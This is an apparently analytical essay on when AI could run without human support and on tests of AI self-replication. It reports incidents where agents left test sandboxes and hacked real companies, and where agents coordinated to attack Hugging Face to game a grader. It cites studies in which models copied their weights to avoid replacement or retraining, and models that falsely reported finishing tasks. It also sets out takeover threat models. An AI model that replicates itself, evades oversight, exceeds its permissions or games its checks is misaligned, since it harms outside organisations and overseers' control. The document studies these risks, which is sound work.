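The machines need all these layers at once, so they run only until the first one fails. One day of grid power and two days of diesel would keep them running for three days, after which the processors would still be in working order but have no electricity.

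Fixing the weakest layer only helps until the next one fails. According to National Geographic, a small automated grid with solar or wind power and batteries could run without people for days, weeks or possibly years. A data centre on such a grid would run until its cooling or machines failed. AI can also run outside big data centres. Fortune describes networks that use spare chips in homes, offices and universities, and a few of those buildings might have solar panels. So an AI could run for a few days without people, or possibly years if it had prepared, but it couldn't replace equipment that wore out.

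### What counts as self-sufficient

Cotra (2026), in *Self-sufficient AI*, counts AI systems as self-sufficient only if they and their chips, power stations, factories and robots could go on copying themselves indefinitely after every human suddenly died. A model that kept running on a solar farm for five years and then stopped wouldn't qualify.

It would be hard for AI systems to keep themselves running indefinitely without people. They could run more copies on the same chips for a while, but according to Planned Obsolescence, they would then have to mine, build and generate more power. As materials ran short, they would have to do new science to find substitutes. They would also have to prepare for rare dangers, such as solar storms that can damage power grids. Cotra wrote in January 2026 that a self-sustaining AI population might exist within five years and was more likely than not within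 ten. Before then, she expects a period in which people still do odd jobs along the supply chain and nobody can be sure whether those jobs are essential.

A later Planned Obsolescence post marks three thresholds on the way there: adequacy, parity and supremacy. An industry's position depends on *H*, the share of output it would lose if all its people were removed, and *M*, the share it would lose if all its machines were removed instead.

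| Threshold | Condition | Applied to AI research | Applied to AI production |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Adequacy | *H* first drops below 100% | AI systems alone make some progress towards better AI, however slowly | Machines alone turn out some new chips and power to run them |
| Parity | *M* first exceeds *H* | Losing the AI systems would slow research more than losing the researchers | Losing the AI systems would cut output more than losing every worker |
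| Supremacy | *H* first drops below zero | Research would go faster without the researchers | Output would rise if the workers left |

*H* and *M* don't have to add up to 100 per cent, because people and machines make each other more productive. Farmers who gave up their machinery would probably lose well over 90 per cent of their harvest. But machinery without farmers would produce nothing, so agriculture hasn't even reached adequacy. Chess is past supremacy, because a human partner only makes a computer play worse.

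For AI research, Cotra expected adequacy within a couple of years, parity about two years after that, and supremacy within another year. Her best guess was that current agents, left to do the research alone, would get catastrophically stuck within weeks, but she said she wouldn't be totally shocked to learn that they had already reached adequacy. It would be hard to tell, because no company would hand its research to systems that could only just manage it.

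AI production is the physical chain of chips, factories and power stations. Production adequacy comes close to self-sufficiency, which adds the condition that the machines can keep going. Progress in research doesn't itself build robots, so you can't infer much about one threshold from the other unless you accept Cotra's link between them. She argues that AI that had passed supremacy in research would learn physical skills from far less data than today's systems need. The remaining work would mostly be installing AI widely and building enough machines for it to operate. In an interview with 80,000 Hours, a careers advice group, she suggested that this might take only a year or two after AI could beat the best human experts at any job done from a computer. She expects AI to be able to beat them in the early 2030s.

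### Ten years or fifty

Cotra and Timothy B. Lee, who writes the newsletter Understanding AI, debated when AI will become self-sufficient in *How Long Until AI Doesn't Need Humans?*, published in the magazine Asterisk in 2026. Cotra says self-sufficient AI is more likely than not within ten years. Lee thinks that is far too fast. He puts the chance below 10 per cent within twenty years, with a median of fifty years and a 10 to 20 per cent chance that it never happens.

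Part of the disagreement is about robot bodies. Cotra suspects that humanoid robots aren't very useful yet mainly because of their software, so better AI would quickly make existing robots useful. Lee thinks the bodies fall short as well. A human hand has many touch sensors and can pick up something fragile without crushing it, which is much harder for a robot than dancing. *How Fast Could Robot Production Scale Up?* (Denain and Rivière, 2026), a report from the research group Epoch AI, offers some evidence for Cotra's view. It notes that one company, Physical Intelligence, has done high-precision work with simple grippers. Lee concedes that cheap, reliable robots with poor hands could do most jobs if people redesigned the equipment, for example with bigger knobs.

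Lee's point about repair costs seems stronger. A person can work for decades, while a robot that breaks down every few days needs other robots or people to mend it. Keeping *N* robots working when each lasts *L* years requires *N*/*L* new ones a year. Ten million robots that last three years each need about 3.3 million replacements a year. If they last a week, as in one of Lee's examples, they need 520 million. Repairs would reduce these numbers, but they also take work. Lee's favourite precedent is Starship's sidewalk delivery robots, which seemed to work well six years earlier but still aren't everywhere, perhaps because upkeep reduces already thin profits.

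Lee and Cotra also disagree about the chip industry's unwritten skills. Lee imagines that everyone in the semiconductor industry disappears, leaving the machines and textbooks behind, and thinks the rest of humanity might need decades to restart the factories. Thousands of people in Taiwan know which settings stop a particular machine from going wrong. Cotra replies that companies will train AI on this work because it is profitable, and that more capable systems will be able to work out the rest by trial and error. Cotra's forecast assumes that this training happens while people are still around to learn from, so Lee's thought experiment is a better objection to a sudden takeover than to a gradual one.

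That leaves profit, on which I find Lee's case the most persuasive.

 

Replacing a chip factory's staff would save their salaries, but the factory might not run much faster without them. Clara Collier, who moderated, answered that trained staff are scarce wherever companies want to build new factories, and Cotra added that demand for AI chips already strains TSMC, the Taiwanese company that makes most of the advanced ones. Lee accepts that more factories would be profitable. But in most industries the cheapest arrangement is a specialised machine that does 95 to 99 per cent of a job and a person who does the rest, such as carrying parts to the machine. Companies have a profit motive to automate up to 99 per cent of the work and may well stop there, but AI can run without people only if the last 1 per cent is also automated at every mine, port and power line.

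Cotra responds that general-purpose robots could do thousands of small remaining jobs without a special machine for each. She also considers it possible that far more capable AI could design tiny, partly biological machines that copy themselves. Lee doesn't rule that out, but thinks such machines could take decades to develop.

An earlier Japanese study, Yamakawa's *The Path to Self-Sustaining AI* (2024), estimated a longer timescale than either of them. It lists 21 technologies that AI would need to maintain itself, including self-repair, spare parts, energy supply and self-replication. Yamakawa had versions of ChatGPT and Gemini rate the difficulty of each from 1 to 5, and concluded that full independence from human help would probably take more than a century at the current level of technology. The ratings deserve little weight, because in four runs the chatbots rated the work harder when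 there was less human help, but in the fifth, Gemini reversed the order. Yamakawa also warns against trusting the predictions too much. The list is more useful than the scores because it shows how many separate technologies have to work.

### Robots and chip plants in 2026

Cotra and Lee would both watch the number of humanoid robots, which is rising fast. Omdia, a market research firm, counted more than 13,000 shipped in 2025, according to Fortune (2026), with Tesla and Figure AI each shipping a few hundred at most. Counterpoint Research (2026) counted over 22,000 in the first half of 2026 and expects more than 50,000 for the year. Its third-quarter figures, reported in IT之家's *Counterpoint：今年 Q3 全球人形机器人出货突破 1.6 万台，服务场景成核心增长驱动力* (2026), bring the year's total to over 38,000 by the end of September.

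More than 60 per cent of the robots in Counterpoint's half-year count went to entertainment, research and the collection of training data. Manufacturing took 13 per cent and warehouses and logistics 5 per cent, or roughly 4,000 robots in total. Some of these load and unload machines or do assembly work on production lines for electronics and car parts, but Counterpoint still described factory and warehouse use as proof of concept in December. WAM's *China humanoid makers hold 97% of global shipments, report says* (2026) cites a different count, by Smart Analytics Global, in which industrial and commercial uses made up over 70 per cent of 19,100 robots. The counts probably differ because "commercial" could include robots that greet visitors in shops.

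Ordinary industrial robots are still far more common in factories than humanoids, as Lee would expect. Denain and Rivière estimate that manufacturers made about 570,000 robotic arms in 2025. Toyota thinks it may need around 400,000 robots from 2028. Most would be conventional industrial machines, not humanoids as some readers assumed, according to La Opinión's *Toyota planea sumar 400,000 robots a sus fábricas desde 2028* (2026), and the company has no approved budget for them.

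These numbers make self-sufficiency before 2030 look very unlikely, at least with humanoids. IDC (2026) forecasts that annual shipments will pass 510,000 by 2030. If shipments grew steadily to that level from 50,000 in 2026, about 600,000 new humanoids would ship by the end of 2029, while Cotra speaks of needing millions of robot bodies. A breakthrough that made humanoids much more useful would speed up production, but factories take time to build. If demand surged at the end of 2027, Denain and Rivière think production of 1.5 to 3 million a year would be clearly achievable by the end of 2030. Making 10 million a year would take 40,000 to 120,000 factory workers. The ten-year forecast is harder to dismiss, because shipments would reach about 50 million a year in 2036 if they doubled every year from 2026.

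There is much less evidence on chip plants. Overhead carriers already move wafers between machines in modern factories, and Lee supposes that machines do most of the routine work, with people there for when something breaks. Neither Lee nor Cotra had a figure for how physically automated the plants are, and Cotra suggested that somebody find out for TSMC, power stations and the rest of the supply chain.

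### From tens of millions to thousands

Cotra guesses that it takes tens of millions of people to sustain today's AI systems, and Lee didn't dispute it. The guess is rough partly because it isn't obvious whom to count. Muldoon, Valdivia and Badger (2025), in *The politics of artificial intelligence supply chains*, include the preparation and deployment of AI and even its electronic waste. AI also depends on power workers and lorry drivers, who serve everyone and aren't employed by the AI industry. Researchers could perhaps estimate how many workers a data centre depends on by using government tables that record what each industry buys from the others. *The AI Industrial Explosion* uses such tables to examine how fast a fully automated economy could reproduce its own machinery.

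The number of people an AI needs to keep running determines what kind of takeover is possible. Tens of millions of workers need food, hospitals, schools and a reason to work, so an AI that depended on them would have to keep a large part of the world economy going where everyone could see it. A few thousand workers could live in one guarded town. Cotra says that once the number falls to thousands or hundreds, a small group of coerced people or willing defectors becomes a serious part of the threat.

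The skill of the workers AI needs matters as well as their number. Cotra asked Lee about a society in which people with cameras and earpieces do unskilled physical work while AI tells them what to do. Lee thinks this could be possible a decade or more before robots can do everything, though it would take tens of millions of workers, not a thousand. These workers would have much less bargaining power than today's chip engineers, because the AI could replace striking workers with almost anyone.

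Lee doubts that thousands of people would ever be enough, mainly because the work is spread around the world. If a factory needs ore from a mine in Chile, somebody has to be at that mine, and the same goes for telephone poles, forests and crawl spaces everywhere. People could also keep the number high on purpose. Yamakawa suggests that humanity might delay self-sustaining technology to preserve its leverage over AI, but warns that an AI intent on surviving might resist. Any company that went along with the delay would have to leave people in jobs that machines could do more cheaply.

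## Tests of whether AI can copy and sustain itself

An AI system that couldn't replace even one power worker might still move itself to another computer that people maintain and keep running there. Researchers have tested parts of this ability for several years, and since late 2024 some have tested the whole process. In nearly all of these tests, people told the model to copy itself.

### Testing the parts

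The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government organisation that tests advanced models, built a benchmark for this ability called *RepliBench*. Its staff started from the outcome that worried them, an AI system copying itself across the internet, and worked backwards to everything this would require. *RepliBench* groups these requirements under four abilities.

| Ability | What the agent has to do | Example task |
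| --- | --- | --- |
| Obtaining weights | Get its own weights out of the place where the developer keeps them | Move a set of weights to another server despite security measures |
| Obtaining resources | Get the money or computing power to run a copy | Open an account with a cloud company, with simulated email and text-message checks |
| Replicating | Install a working copy on a new machine | Set up copies across a network, each able to do the same task again |
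| Persisting | Keep access to the machine for a long time | Build a system for directing agents on several machines |

Black, Cooper Stickland and colleagues created a benchmark of 86 tasks in 20 groups. It tests the parts of replication separately, partly because a realistic test of the whole would need convincing imitations of banks, cloud companies and security teams. Testing the parts can still help rule replication out, because a model that can't do one of the essential parts probably can't replicate. Nobody yet knows whether a model that can do all of them could do them in a row.

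In the first results, from spring 2025, the best model scored above 50 per cent on 15 of the 20 groups, and on 9 of the 20 when AISI used only the hardest versions. The scoring was generous because it measured the chance that at least one of ten attempts would succeed, so a model that succeeds on 7 per cent of single attempts scores just over 50 per cent. Models were good at using cloud companies' websites and handling cryptocurrency, and they sometimes persuaded simulated people to give them money. They all failed the identity check, which required a selfie and a matching fake ID card. Black and colleagues concluded that the models didn't yet pose a credible threat of self-replication.

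Some models may have scored low because they were unwilling to do the tasks. AISI saw some models report finishing tasks they had never started, and others refuse once they noticed that the environment was simulated.

The scores rose quickly. According to AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report*, published in December 2025, the best model from early 2023 succeeded less than 5 per cent of the time on 11 of the 20 groups. By summer 2025, two models succeeded more than 60 per cent of the time. They were still better at getting money and computing power than at installing themselves and staying in place, and AISI notes that the tasks are simplified versions of what an escaping system would face. Eight models had a similar success rate on a separate benchmark, *SOCK* (2025), completing 26 of 40 attempts (65 per cent), though the benchmark counts copying a file on the same computer as well as the harder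 task of copying to a neighbouring one.

An agent that scores 60 per cent on separate tasks would have a much lower chance of replicating. If replication takes four steps, one for each ability, and the agent has an independent 60 per cent chance of completing each, its chance of completing all four is 0.6 × 0.6 × 0.6 × 0.6, or about 13 per cent.

That calculation assumes only one try per step. With three tries, the chance of passing each step rises to about 94 per cent, and the chance of completing all four to about 77 per cent. But not every failure allows a retry. An agent that fails to open one cloud account can try another company, while a failed attempt to steal its own weights may alert the developer. The steps also probably aren't independent, since a model that is good at one kind of computer work is usually good at others. The separate scores therefore leave a very wide range for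 the chance of completing all four steps, and researchers had to run the whole sequence to narrow it.

### Running the whole sequence

Researchers at Fudan University in Shanghai ran the first widely reported tests of this kind. They connected two open-weight models, one from Meta and one from Alibaba, to tools and told each to make a working copy of itself. According to BGR's *AI can now replicate itself*, Meta's model succeeded in five of ten trials and Alibaba's in nine. In one version, the researchers also told the model to instruct its copy to do the same. When files were missing or programs conflicted, the models fixed the problem themselves, sometimes by restarting the computer.

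The paper announced that AI had crossed a "red line", which made the result sound more alarming than it was. The models had been told to copy themselves and already had access to the computer they were copying themselves to. A follow-up in 2025 reported a 70 per cent success rate with a smaller Alibaba model, which also had direct access. These tests showed that a model can install a copy of itself, which is unsurprising now that people use models to install software every day.

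*Language Models Can Autonomously Hack and Self-Replicate* (Air, Volkov and colleagues, 2026), a Palisade Research paper, tested whether AI agents could break into a target computer, copy a model's weights and supporting software onto it, and start the copy. Each target had one planted security weakness. A run counted as a success if the new copy answered a request. The table gives the results for six models from Anthropic (Claude) and OpenAI (GPT).

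| Model | Released | Working copies | Success rate without refusals | Success rate counting refusals as failures |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Claude Opus 4 | May 2025 | 2 of 36 | 6% | 6% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | November 2025 | 6 of 37 | 16% | 14% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | February 2026 | 29 of 36 | 81% | 72% |
| GPT-5 | August 2025 | 0 of 47 | 0% | 0% |
| GPT-5.1 | November 2025 | 0 of 85 | 0% | 0% |
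| GPT-5.4 | March 2026 | 12 of 36 | 33% | 15% |

The rise from 6 to 81 per cent took nine months. Air and colleagues reasonably left refusals out because they wanted to measure ability, but refusals would affect what happens in practice, and GPT-5.4 refused in 46 of its 82 runs.

The 81 per cent is the rate at which Claude installed a different model. Anthropic and OpenAI keep their weights secret, so their models couldn't copy themselves and installed Alibaba's open-weight model Qwen instead. Only the Qwen models copied themselves. A large one succeeded in 19 per cent of the runs in which it didn't refuse. A newer and smaller one, Qwen3.6-27B, managed 33 per cent, and it runs on a single data-centre chip that costs one or two dollars an hour to rent.

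Opus 4 gained full control of the target in all 36 of its runs, but transferred the weights in only 8 and produced 2 working copies. Opus 4.5 transferred the weights in 32 of 37 runs, but produced only 6 working copies. So Anthropic's models were already good at breaking into these easy targets, and what improved was ordinary computer administration, such as moving a huge file and getting fussy software to run. Companies pay for this skill in coding agents, so it will probably keep improving whether or not anyone wants models to replicate.

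Air and colleagues also tested whether a copy could make the next copy. They rented four computers, in Canada, the United States, Finland and India, and gave Qwen3.6-27B a single instruction on the first. It broke into the second and started a copy there. That copy did the same to the third computer, and the next copy to the fourth. The chain took 2 hours and 41 minutes without human help, and then the researchers stopped it. In a larger set of runs with the bigger Qwen model, the success rate was only 9 per cent for the second link of the chain and 6 per cent for the third.

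Air and colleagues acknowledge that their targets had no firewalls or intruder detection, that the login details were unusually easy to find, and that the instruction named the computer to attack. Real targets would also need chips powerful enough to run the model. The copying would be conspicuous on most computers, which rarely receive a file of about 119 gigabytes and then start running their chips hard, although companies that work with AI do this routinely.

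An AI agent may be able to get around the problem of file size by copying only its character and instructions. *Personality Self-Replicators*, an online essay, points out that for agents built with tools like OpenClaw, these fit in text files of about 50 kilobytes, more than two million times smaller than Palisade's weights. Such an agent could copy itself instantly, but the copy would still need somebody else's model to run. This makes it easier to spread but also easier to cut off, since the company that supplies the model could close the account.

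While success rates were rising, Anthropic and OpenAI lowered the priority of replication in their safety rules. According to Air and colleagues, Anthropic's policy originally listed replication as a trigger for stronger safeguards, a 2024 version made it only a checkpoint, and the 2026 version dropped it from the policy's safeguard thresholds. OpenAI moved replication to a research category that no longer affects whether the company releases a model.

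### Spreading through a network

Each computer in Palisade's chain infected one other computer, whereas a computer worm, a program that spreads by copying itself, infects as many as it can. *AI Agents Enable Adaptive Computer Worms* (Guan, Blanchard and colleagues, 2026) describes a worm that uses an AI model to decide how to proceed on each machine. Older worms such as WannaCry followed a fixed script. The researchers released the new worm 15 times into a sealed network of 33 simulated machines, including servers, office computers and small connected devices, and left it alone for seven days each time.

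On average, the worm copied itself to 20.4 of the 33 machines, or 61.8 per cent, and copies made further copies for up to seven generations. The worm used an ordinary open-weight model from 2025 that fits on a single chip. Individual attempts to take over a machine succeeded only 44 per cent of the time, but the worm spread further because other copies kept retrying the machines where attempts had failed. Copies on machines without a suitable chip used a model running elsewhere in the network.

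In the main runs, Guan and colleagues saved chips by answering all the worm's questions from their own shared pool, so the copies didn't have to set up the model themselves. They tested model setup separately, and 68.8 per cent of 32 attempts succeeded. The model kept making errors when it tried to write the copying steps itself, so they also wrote tools that handled much of the copying. A good deal of the skill was therefore in software written by people.

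The network was also much easier to attack than a real one. Every machine had at least one planted weakness, every machine could reach every other, and none ran antivirus software. Guan and colleagues deliberately gave the worm no means of hiding. The worm took about five days to reach half the network, long enough for an alert company to respond. They call this kind of worm a present capability, which is right if they mean that somebody can build one, but the tests don't show how it would do in a well-defended network.

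Several times, the agent changed its own code after an attempt failed. Guan and colleagues had put all the controls that contained the agent outside the simulated machines, where it couldn't reach them.

### Small models on cheap devices

Palisade's and Guan's copies needed data-centre chips, which are expensive and scarce, and which owners tend to look after. On 12 October 2026, Anthropic published tests of whether AI could instead use cheap internet-connected devices that people rarely update, such as televisions and ovens. These have little memory, so only small models fit. People usually describe a model's size by how many parameters it has. Parameters are the individual numbers in a model's weights file.

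In one experiment, Anthropic bought 15 Android TV boxes for about $55 each and split a model with 26 billion parameters across them, so that each box did part of every calculation and passed its result on. Together they produced 0.39 tokens (words or parts of words) a second, according to Townhall's *Anthropic Says AI Models May Soon Replicate Across Household Devices* (2026). Guan's worm needed hundreds of calls to its model for each machine it attacked. If an attack took 300 calls of 500 tokens each, the TV boxes would need more than four days to generate the text for one attack. Gulf News' *AI could soon copy itself across smart TVs, home devices, Anthropic warns* reports that a smaller model, with 9 billion parameters, ran on eight of the nine types of device that Anthropic tried.

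In another experiment, Anthropic put an agent in a private network of eight simulated devices, which its researchers had deliberately left open without a password. The agent copied a small model from device to device and reached all eight in four out of five runs, according to Mediafax's *Inteligența artificială ar putea ajunge să se copieze singură*. But a more capable model on separate servers controlled the agent, so the small model did not direct its own spread.

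Anthropic also tested whether a model could manage the whole process alone. The Straits Times' *AI models may soon self-replicate without access to data centres* reports that models with fewer than 30 billion parameters could do many of the individual steps but struggled to complete the sequence. In simplified tests without some of the security steps, GLM-5.2 and stronger models completed it. Cybernews' *Self-replicating AI models could soon usurp your fridge, Anthropic warns* reports that GLM-5.2 was the only open-weight model to do so. No model small enough to run on a television could yet complete the whole process.

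Anthropic expects this gap to close soon. It estimates that if small models keep improving at their past rate, one that fits on cheap devices may be able to replicate itself by the end of 2026. It thinks such a system would probably spread slowly, taking days to double in number, and compares it to a "digital slime mold".

Ravid Shwartz Ziv, an AI researcher at Meta, said the tests were interesting engineering but not evidence that AI worms are spreading in the real world. Ciaran Martin, who used to run Britain's National Cyber Security Centre, told Reuters that running a model on cheap televisions wasn't a major threat in itself, and suggested that Anthropic was exaggerating somewhat. Both describe the experiments accurately. Commercial interests could influence either side, since Anthropic sells closed models and was warning about open-weight ones, while Meta has published open-weight models.

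Other outside experts took the warning more seriously. Zhengxiong Li, a computer scientist at the University of Colorado Denver, told Reuters that a model behaving like a worm could find its own ways into devices, and would be much harder to stop if it didn't depend on a central service. Jessica Ji of Georgetown University thought the possibility was worth studying but said nobody knows how likely it is.

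Weak devices are almost certainly plentiful. Cybernews mentions Kimwolf, a network of more than 1.8 million hijacked Android devices found in 2025, which operated without advanced AI. If each device were as powerful as Anthropic's TV boxes, the network could run about 120,000 very slow copies of the 26-billion-parameter model.

Anthropic's forecast had not come true by the end of October. In *What Happens When AI Starts Self-Replicating?*, Bonifacic (2026) still described it as a warning about the near future and thought the threat less novel than it seemed. As of early December, the deadline is a few weeks away. The forecast is that a small model will have the ability to replicate itself, so people may not notice it has come true until somebody tests for it. If a small model passed a simplified test in December, Anthropic would be roughly right even if no televisions had been infected.

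### When copies would multiply

A population of AI copies, like an infectious disease, grows only if each copy leaves more than one lasting successor on average. A single successful copy is therefore not enough. The average number of successors is *a* × *p*, where *a* is the average number of attempts a copy makes before somebody removes it and *p* is the chance that an attempt produces a lasting copy.

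Qwen3.6-27B achieved a success rate of 33 per cent. At that rate, if each copy gets two attempts before removal, it leaves 0.66 successors on average, and a population of 100 copies shrinks to about 13 after five generations. With four attempts, each copy leaves 1.32 successors on average, and the 100 grow to about 400. The model is equally capable in both cases, but people find and delete the copies sooner in the first.

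The published tests measure *p* under favourable conditions and don't measure *a*, because nobody was trying to remove the copies. In Air and colleagues' tests, each replication took 30 to 60 minutes, while the typical company took ten days to detect an intruder, according to a 2024 report they cite. A copy could make at least 240 attempts in ten days, which would be plenty even at a success rate of 6 per cent.

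The first limit on a self-copying agent would probably be a shortage of targets. If only one suitable machine in a thousand has a weakness that the agent can use, a success rate of 33 per cent on weak machines becomes 0.033 per cent overall. Each copy would then need about 3,000 attempts to replace itself, though it could give up quickly on most. Air and colleagues think the main obstacle outside the laboratory is probably finding computers that have the right chips, can be reached and are weak enough. Spreading also gets harder over time. In Guan's network, growth slowed as the easy machines ran out, even though nobody was trying to stop the spread.

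At one or two dollars an hour, the chip for one small copy of an agent costs $24 to $48 a day. An agent that paid for itself would have to earn that much for each copy to keep running, and more to add a second one. It would also need somewhere to keep the money. The models AISI tested in 2025 were good at dealing with cloud companies but failed identity checks, which suggests that opening a bank account would be harder for them than renting a server. AISI expected models to do better on these checks as image generators improved.

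### Copying without being asked

Air and colleagues separate capability, whether a system can replicate, from propensity, whether it tries to. Propensity is harder to test, because asking a model to copy itself doesn't show whether it would try to unprompted. Researchers usually give the model another task, arrange the situation so that copying itself would help, and observe what it does.

Air and colleagues summarise three studies in which models tried to copy themselves. Meinke and colleagues (2024) told models that they were about to be replaced, and the models sometimes tried to copy their weights to another server. Greenblatt and colleagues (2024) trained Claude 3 Opus on documents indicating that its developer would retrain it to comply with harmful requests. It then tried to take its own weights in 35 to 80 per cent of trials, against 0.5 per cent in the comparison group. Zhang and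 colleagues (2025) put agents under operational pressure while they controlled software that manages many computers, and over half of the models tried to replicate themselves.

The last result may mean the least, although it sounds the worst, because starting another copy of a program when there is too much work is a normal use of that software. An agent that does this may be handling its workload without trying to escape. In Greenblatt's study, the trained-in belief clearly made the difference, since the comparison group almost never showed the behaviour. Researchers built the situations in all these studies to bring the behaviour out, and nobody knows how often similar situations arise in real work.

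AISI, which has tested more than 30 advanced systems, reported in December 2025 that it had seen no evidence of models spontaneously trying to replicate. That is reassuring, but models sometimes notice that they are being tested and may behave differently when they do. Models can also mistake a real setting for a test. In security tests that Anthropic later reviewed, Claude models took the real internet for a simulation and broke into outside systems.

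There is some reason to expect models' propensity to replicate to rise. Air and colleagues note that companies are training models to pursue longer tasks, and a system with a long task does better if it keeps running and controls more resources. This argument is theoretical, and they say that current systems may have no persistent motive to replicate. But a worm doesn't need its own motive, because a criminal or a government could instruct it to replicate, as the researchers did, and could choose an open-weight model whose safety training someone had already removed.

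### How far along the four levels

All these systems reached level 1, since they finished a complicated task without help. Guan's worm also reached a narrow form of level 2, because it ran for seven days with nobody correcting it. It kept going because its many copies retried each other's failures. That works when the job is to break into as many machines as possible, but it wouldn't help much with a job that allows only one attempt.

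Level 3 requires a system to find its own computing power and set up a working copy there. Qwen3.6-27B did the copying in Palisade's chain, and Guan's worm did it on a larger scale with more help. In both cases people had prepared the machines and made sure they were vulnerable, so I'd call this level 3 under laboratory conditions. Nobody has publicly shown a system that finds its own targets on the open internet, keeps its copies running while people try to delete them, and replaces the ones it loses. Researchers have good reasons not to try most of these remaining steps outside a sealed network, so the lack of a demonstration is weaker evidence than usual that AI can't do them.

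None of the tests involves level 4, because every copy ran on chips that people had made and installed, with electricity that people supplied. A power cut would stop a model running on 15 TV boxes, for example.

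## What AI agents have done outside the laboratory

In the laboratory tests, researchers told the models to spread and prepared the machines for them. In 2026, AI agents got into the computers of companies that had not agreed to take part in a test. Nobody had told the agents to attack those companies, and some of the companies didn't notice until an AI developer contacted them.

### Security tests that reached real companies

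Before releasing a model, AI companies test how well it can hack, often with an exercise called capture the flag. The tester gives the model a made-up scenario and tells it to find secret information, the flag, on another computer. Testers usually switch off the filters that stop customers from using the model for hacking, to see the most it can do. Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and Meta all used exercises from Irregular, an Israeli testing company. The exercises were supposed to be cut off from the internet, but a set-up mistake left them connected.

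Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) describes a review of 141,006 past test runs that found three incidents. Anthropic (2026) later reported a fourth, from January, that the first review had missed. The company then scanned about 481 million transcripts, the step-by-step records of what a model wrote and did. The first pass picked out 9.2 million with signs of internet access, and Claude reviewed those. The scan found the same four incidents and no others that were as serious.

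In all four, the instructions told Claude that it was in a simulation without internet access, but not which computers it could attack. It then worked for roughly 10 to 34 hours in each run without anyone stepping in.

In the incident with the most serious impact, the made-up target had the same name as a real company. Claude Opus 4.7 couldn't reach the made-up target, so in four runs it broke into the real company and took login details and several hundred rows of data. Its written reasoning shows that in all four runs it recognised the company as real and carried on.

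Claude Mythos 5 published a harmful software package on PyPI, the public library from which most Python programmers install software. It needed an email address to do this, and getting one required a phone number, which cost money. It tried several ways to get the money and failed, then found a free email service that worked. PyPI's security systems removed the package after about an hour, but by then 15 real systems had run it. One belonged to a security company, and Claude used that company's login details to get further into its systems.

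In one of the other two incidents, an internal research model scanned about 9,000 targets and broke into one company's application, then stopped when it concluded that the company was real. In the other, an early version of Claude Opus 4.6 broke into outside systems after it had tried and failed to abort its task.

Anthropic first described the three incidents it knew of as closer to an operational failure than to a fault in the models, since Claude had kept writing that it was in a simulation. By September it had changed its view, after its researchers restarted Mythos 5 from points within the run and gave it clearer evidence that the internet was real. Mythos 5 became more likely to admit that it might do real harm, but it mostly went ahead anyway until the evidence was unambiguous. The research model had decided to stop in the original run, but it kept attacking in most of its reruns.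 Anthropic now says that the models interpreted evidence in whatever way let them continue. It still found no sign that they had any goal beyond the exercise or tried to hide what they had done.

Google's three cases happened in May. *Google is the latest AI lab with a security testing mishap* (Sabin, 2026) reports that a fictional target again shared its name with a real company. Gemini got into one system by guessing passwords and into two others with login details left in public. According to Google, it stopped each time it identified the systems as real. Irregular told Google in late July, and the *Wall Street Journal* made the cases public in September. According to Engadget's *Google Gemini also escaped its testing environment and hacked three companies*, Google hadn't thought the cases needed disclosing because the companies came to no harm.

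Less is public about Meta's case. Hindustan Times' *Meta's AI model ‘hacked’ another company's systems during testing* reports that Muse Spark 1.1 gained access to an unnamed company's systems and made changes there. Irregular noticed and told Meta. In another case at Irregular, an OpenAI model that had been told it was offline took over a real website with the same name as its fictional target (OpenAI, 2026).

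Jake Moore, a security adviser quoted in ITPro's *Anthropic joins OpenAI in admitting loss of control in cybersecurity tests*, says the Anthropic cases show that AI models get onto the internet only when people give them access. That is accurate for all the Irregular cases. Hiltzik makes the same argument about AI in general, but it fits the next case much less well.

### Twelve hundred agents and a message board

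On 8 July 2026, OpenAI started tens of thousands of agents on a hacking test called ExploitGym. Each was supposed to work alone and offline. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) says that the company's models had never solved 198 of the 898 tasks, and some of those may have been impossible. The agents could reach one shared service, which OpenAI used to supply them with software. Some agents that were stuck found that they could use the service to leave messages for each other, and then to get onto the internet.

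OpenAI let three outsiders examine what happened next: two staff members of METR, an independent group that evaluates AI systems, and the chief scientist of Redwood Research, which works on AI safety. Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026), in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, found that about 1,200 agents had sent more than 70,000 messages and files in less than a week. About 700 of the agents joined an attack on Hugging Face, a site where people share AI models and data.

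The agents attacked Hugging Face to look for data that would show how their answers would be marked. They had already found a way to work out the answers by cheating, but they expected the automatic marker to check their method. OpenAI's marker didn't do this, so the attack couldn't have improved their scores.

The agents were fairly well organised. One handed out hundreds of jobs. When agents were close to running out of budget, others recruited them to try experiments that would probably ruin their own tasks. The agents also got in each other's way, and a few refused to take part. One called the attack "clearly unethical" and wrote, "We won't."

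Hugging Face announced the intrusion on 16 July. OpenAI's security monitoring raised an alert on 19 July. By then, agents had also gained administrator control of an OpenAI research cluster. OpenAI began stopping the test that day, and on 20 July it connected the alert to the intrusion.

OpenAI was supplying the chips and electricity and could have stopped the agents at any moment, but for 11 days it didn't know it needed to. One of its teams had seen agents using a message board in late May, but the people who handled a related security problem in July didn't know how much that mattered. The software OpenAI uses to read its models' reasoning wasn't switched on for this test. OpenAI thinks the software would have raised the alarm more than a day before the agents got into Hugging Face.

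The agents' dependence did limit them in another way. Although they had broken into other people's computers, they were still running on OpenAI's, and only for as long as OpenAI's test lasted. By the morning of 12 July, many of the test runs had ended, including those of every agent that had been central to coordinating the attack. Wijk and colleagues think this is partly why activity against Hugging Face fell so sharply.

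### A wiki and a suspicious maintainer

Like the Hugging Face agents, other OpenAI agents found a message board. In May, during timed web searches, they discovered that they could edit DSEWiki, a little-known German site about programming, although OpenAI meant them to read the internet but not write to it. According to eSecurity Planet's *OpenAI Confirms AI Agents Used German Wiki to Bypass Restrictions* (2026), they kept posting after the site's administrator started deleting their pages, and Reuters counted more than 15,000 edits.

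Independent researchers brought this case to light. *OpenAI's AI agents secretly used a German wiki website* (Nolan, 2026) reports that OpenAI had known about it for weeks. OpenAI acknowledged the episode after Reuters published the story, and said that such incidents called for more openness (*OpenAI acknowledges 'wiki incident' and need for more transparency*, Reuters, 2026). Within days, the same researchers had found more websites that the agents had apparently used (Fortune, 2026).

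AISI, the British institute behind *RepliBench*, deliberately gave agents internet access in a hacking exercise so that they could download tools. It ran the exercise 122 times with seven models. The instructions listed the networks that the agents could attack, but not what they could do on the rest of the internet. AISI's *Incident Report* (2026) counts 19 actions against real people or organisations, in 10 of the runs. Mythos 5 took 17 of these actions and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol took two.

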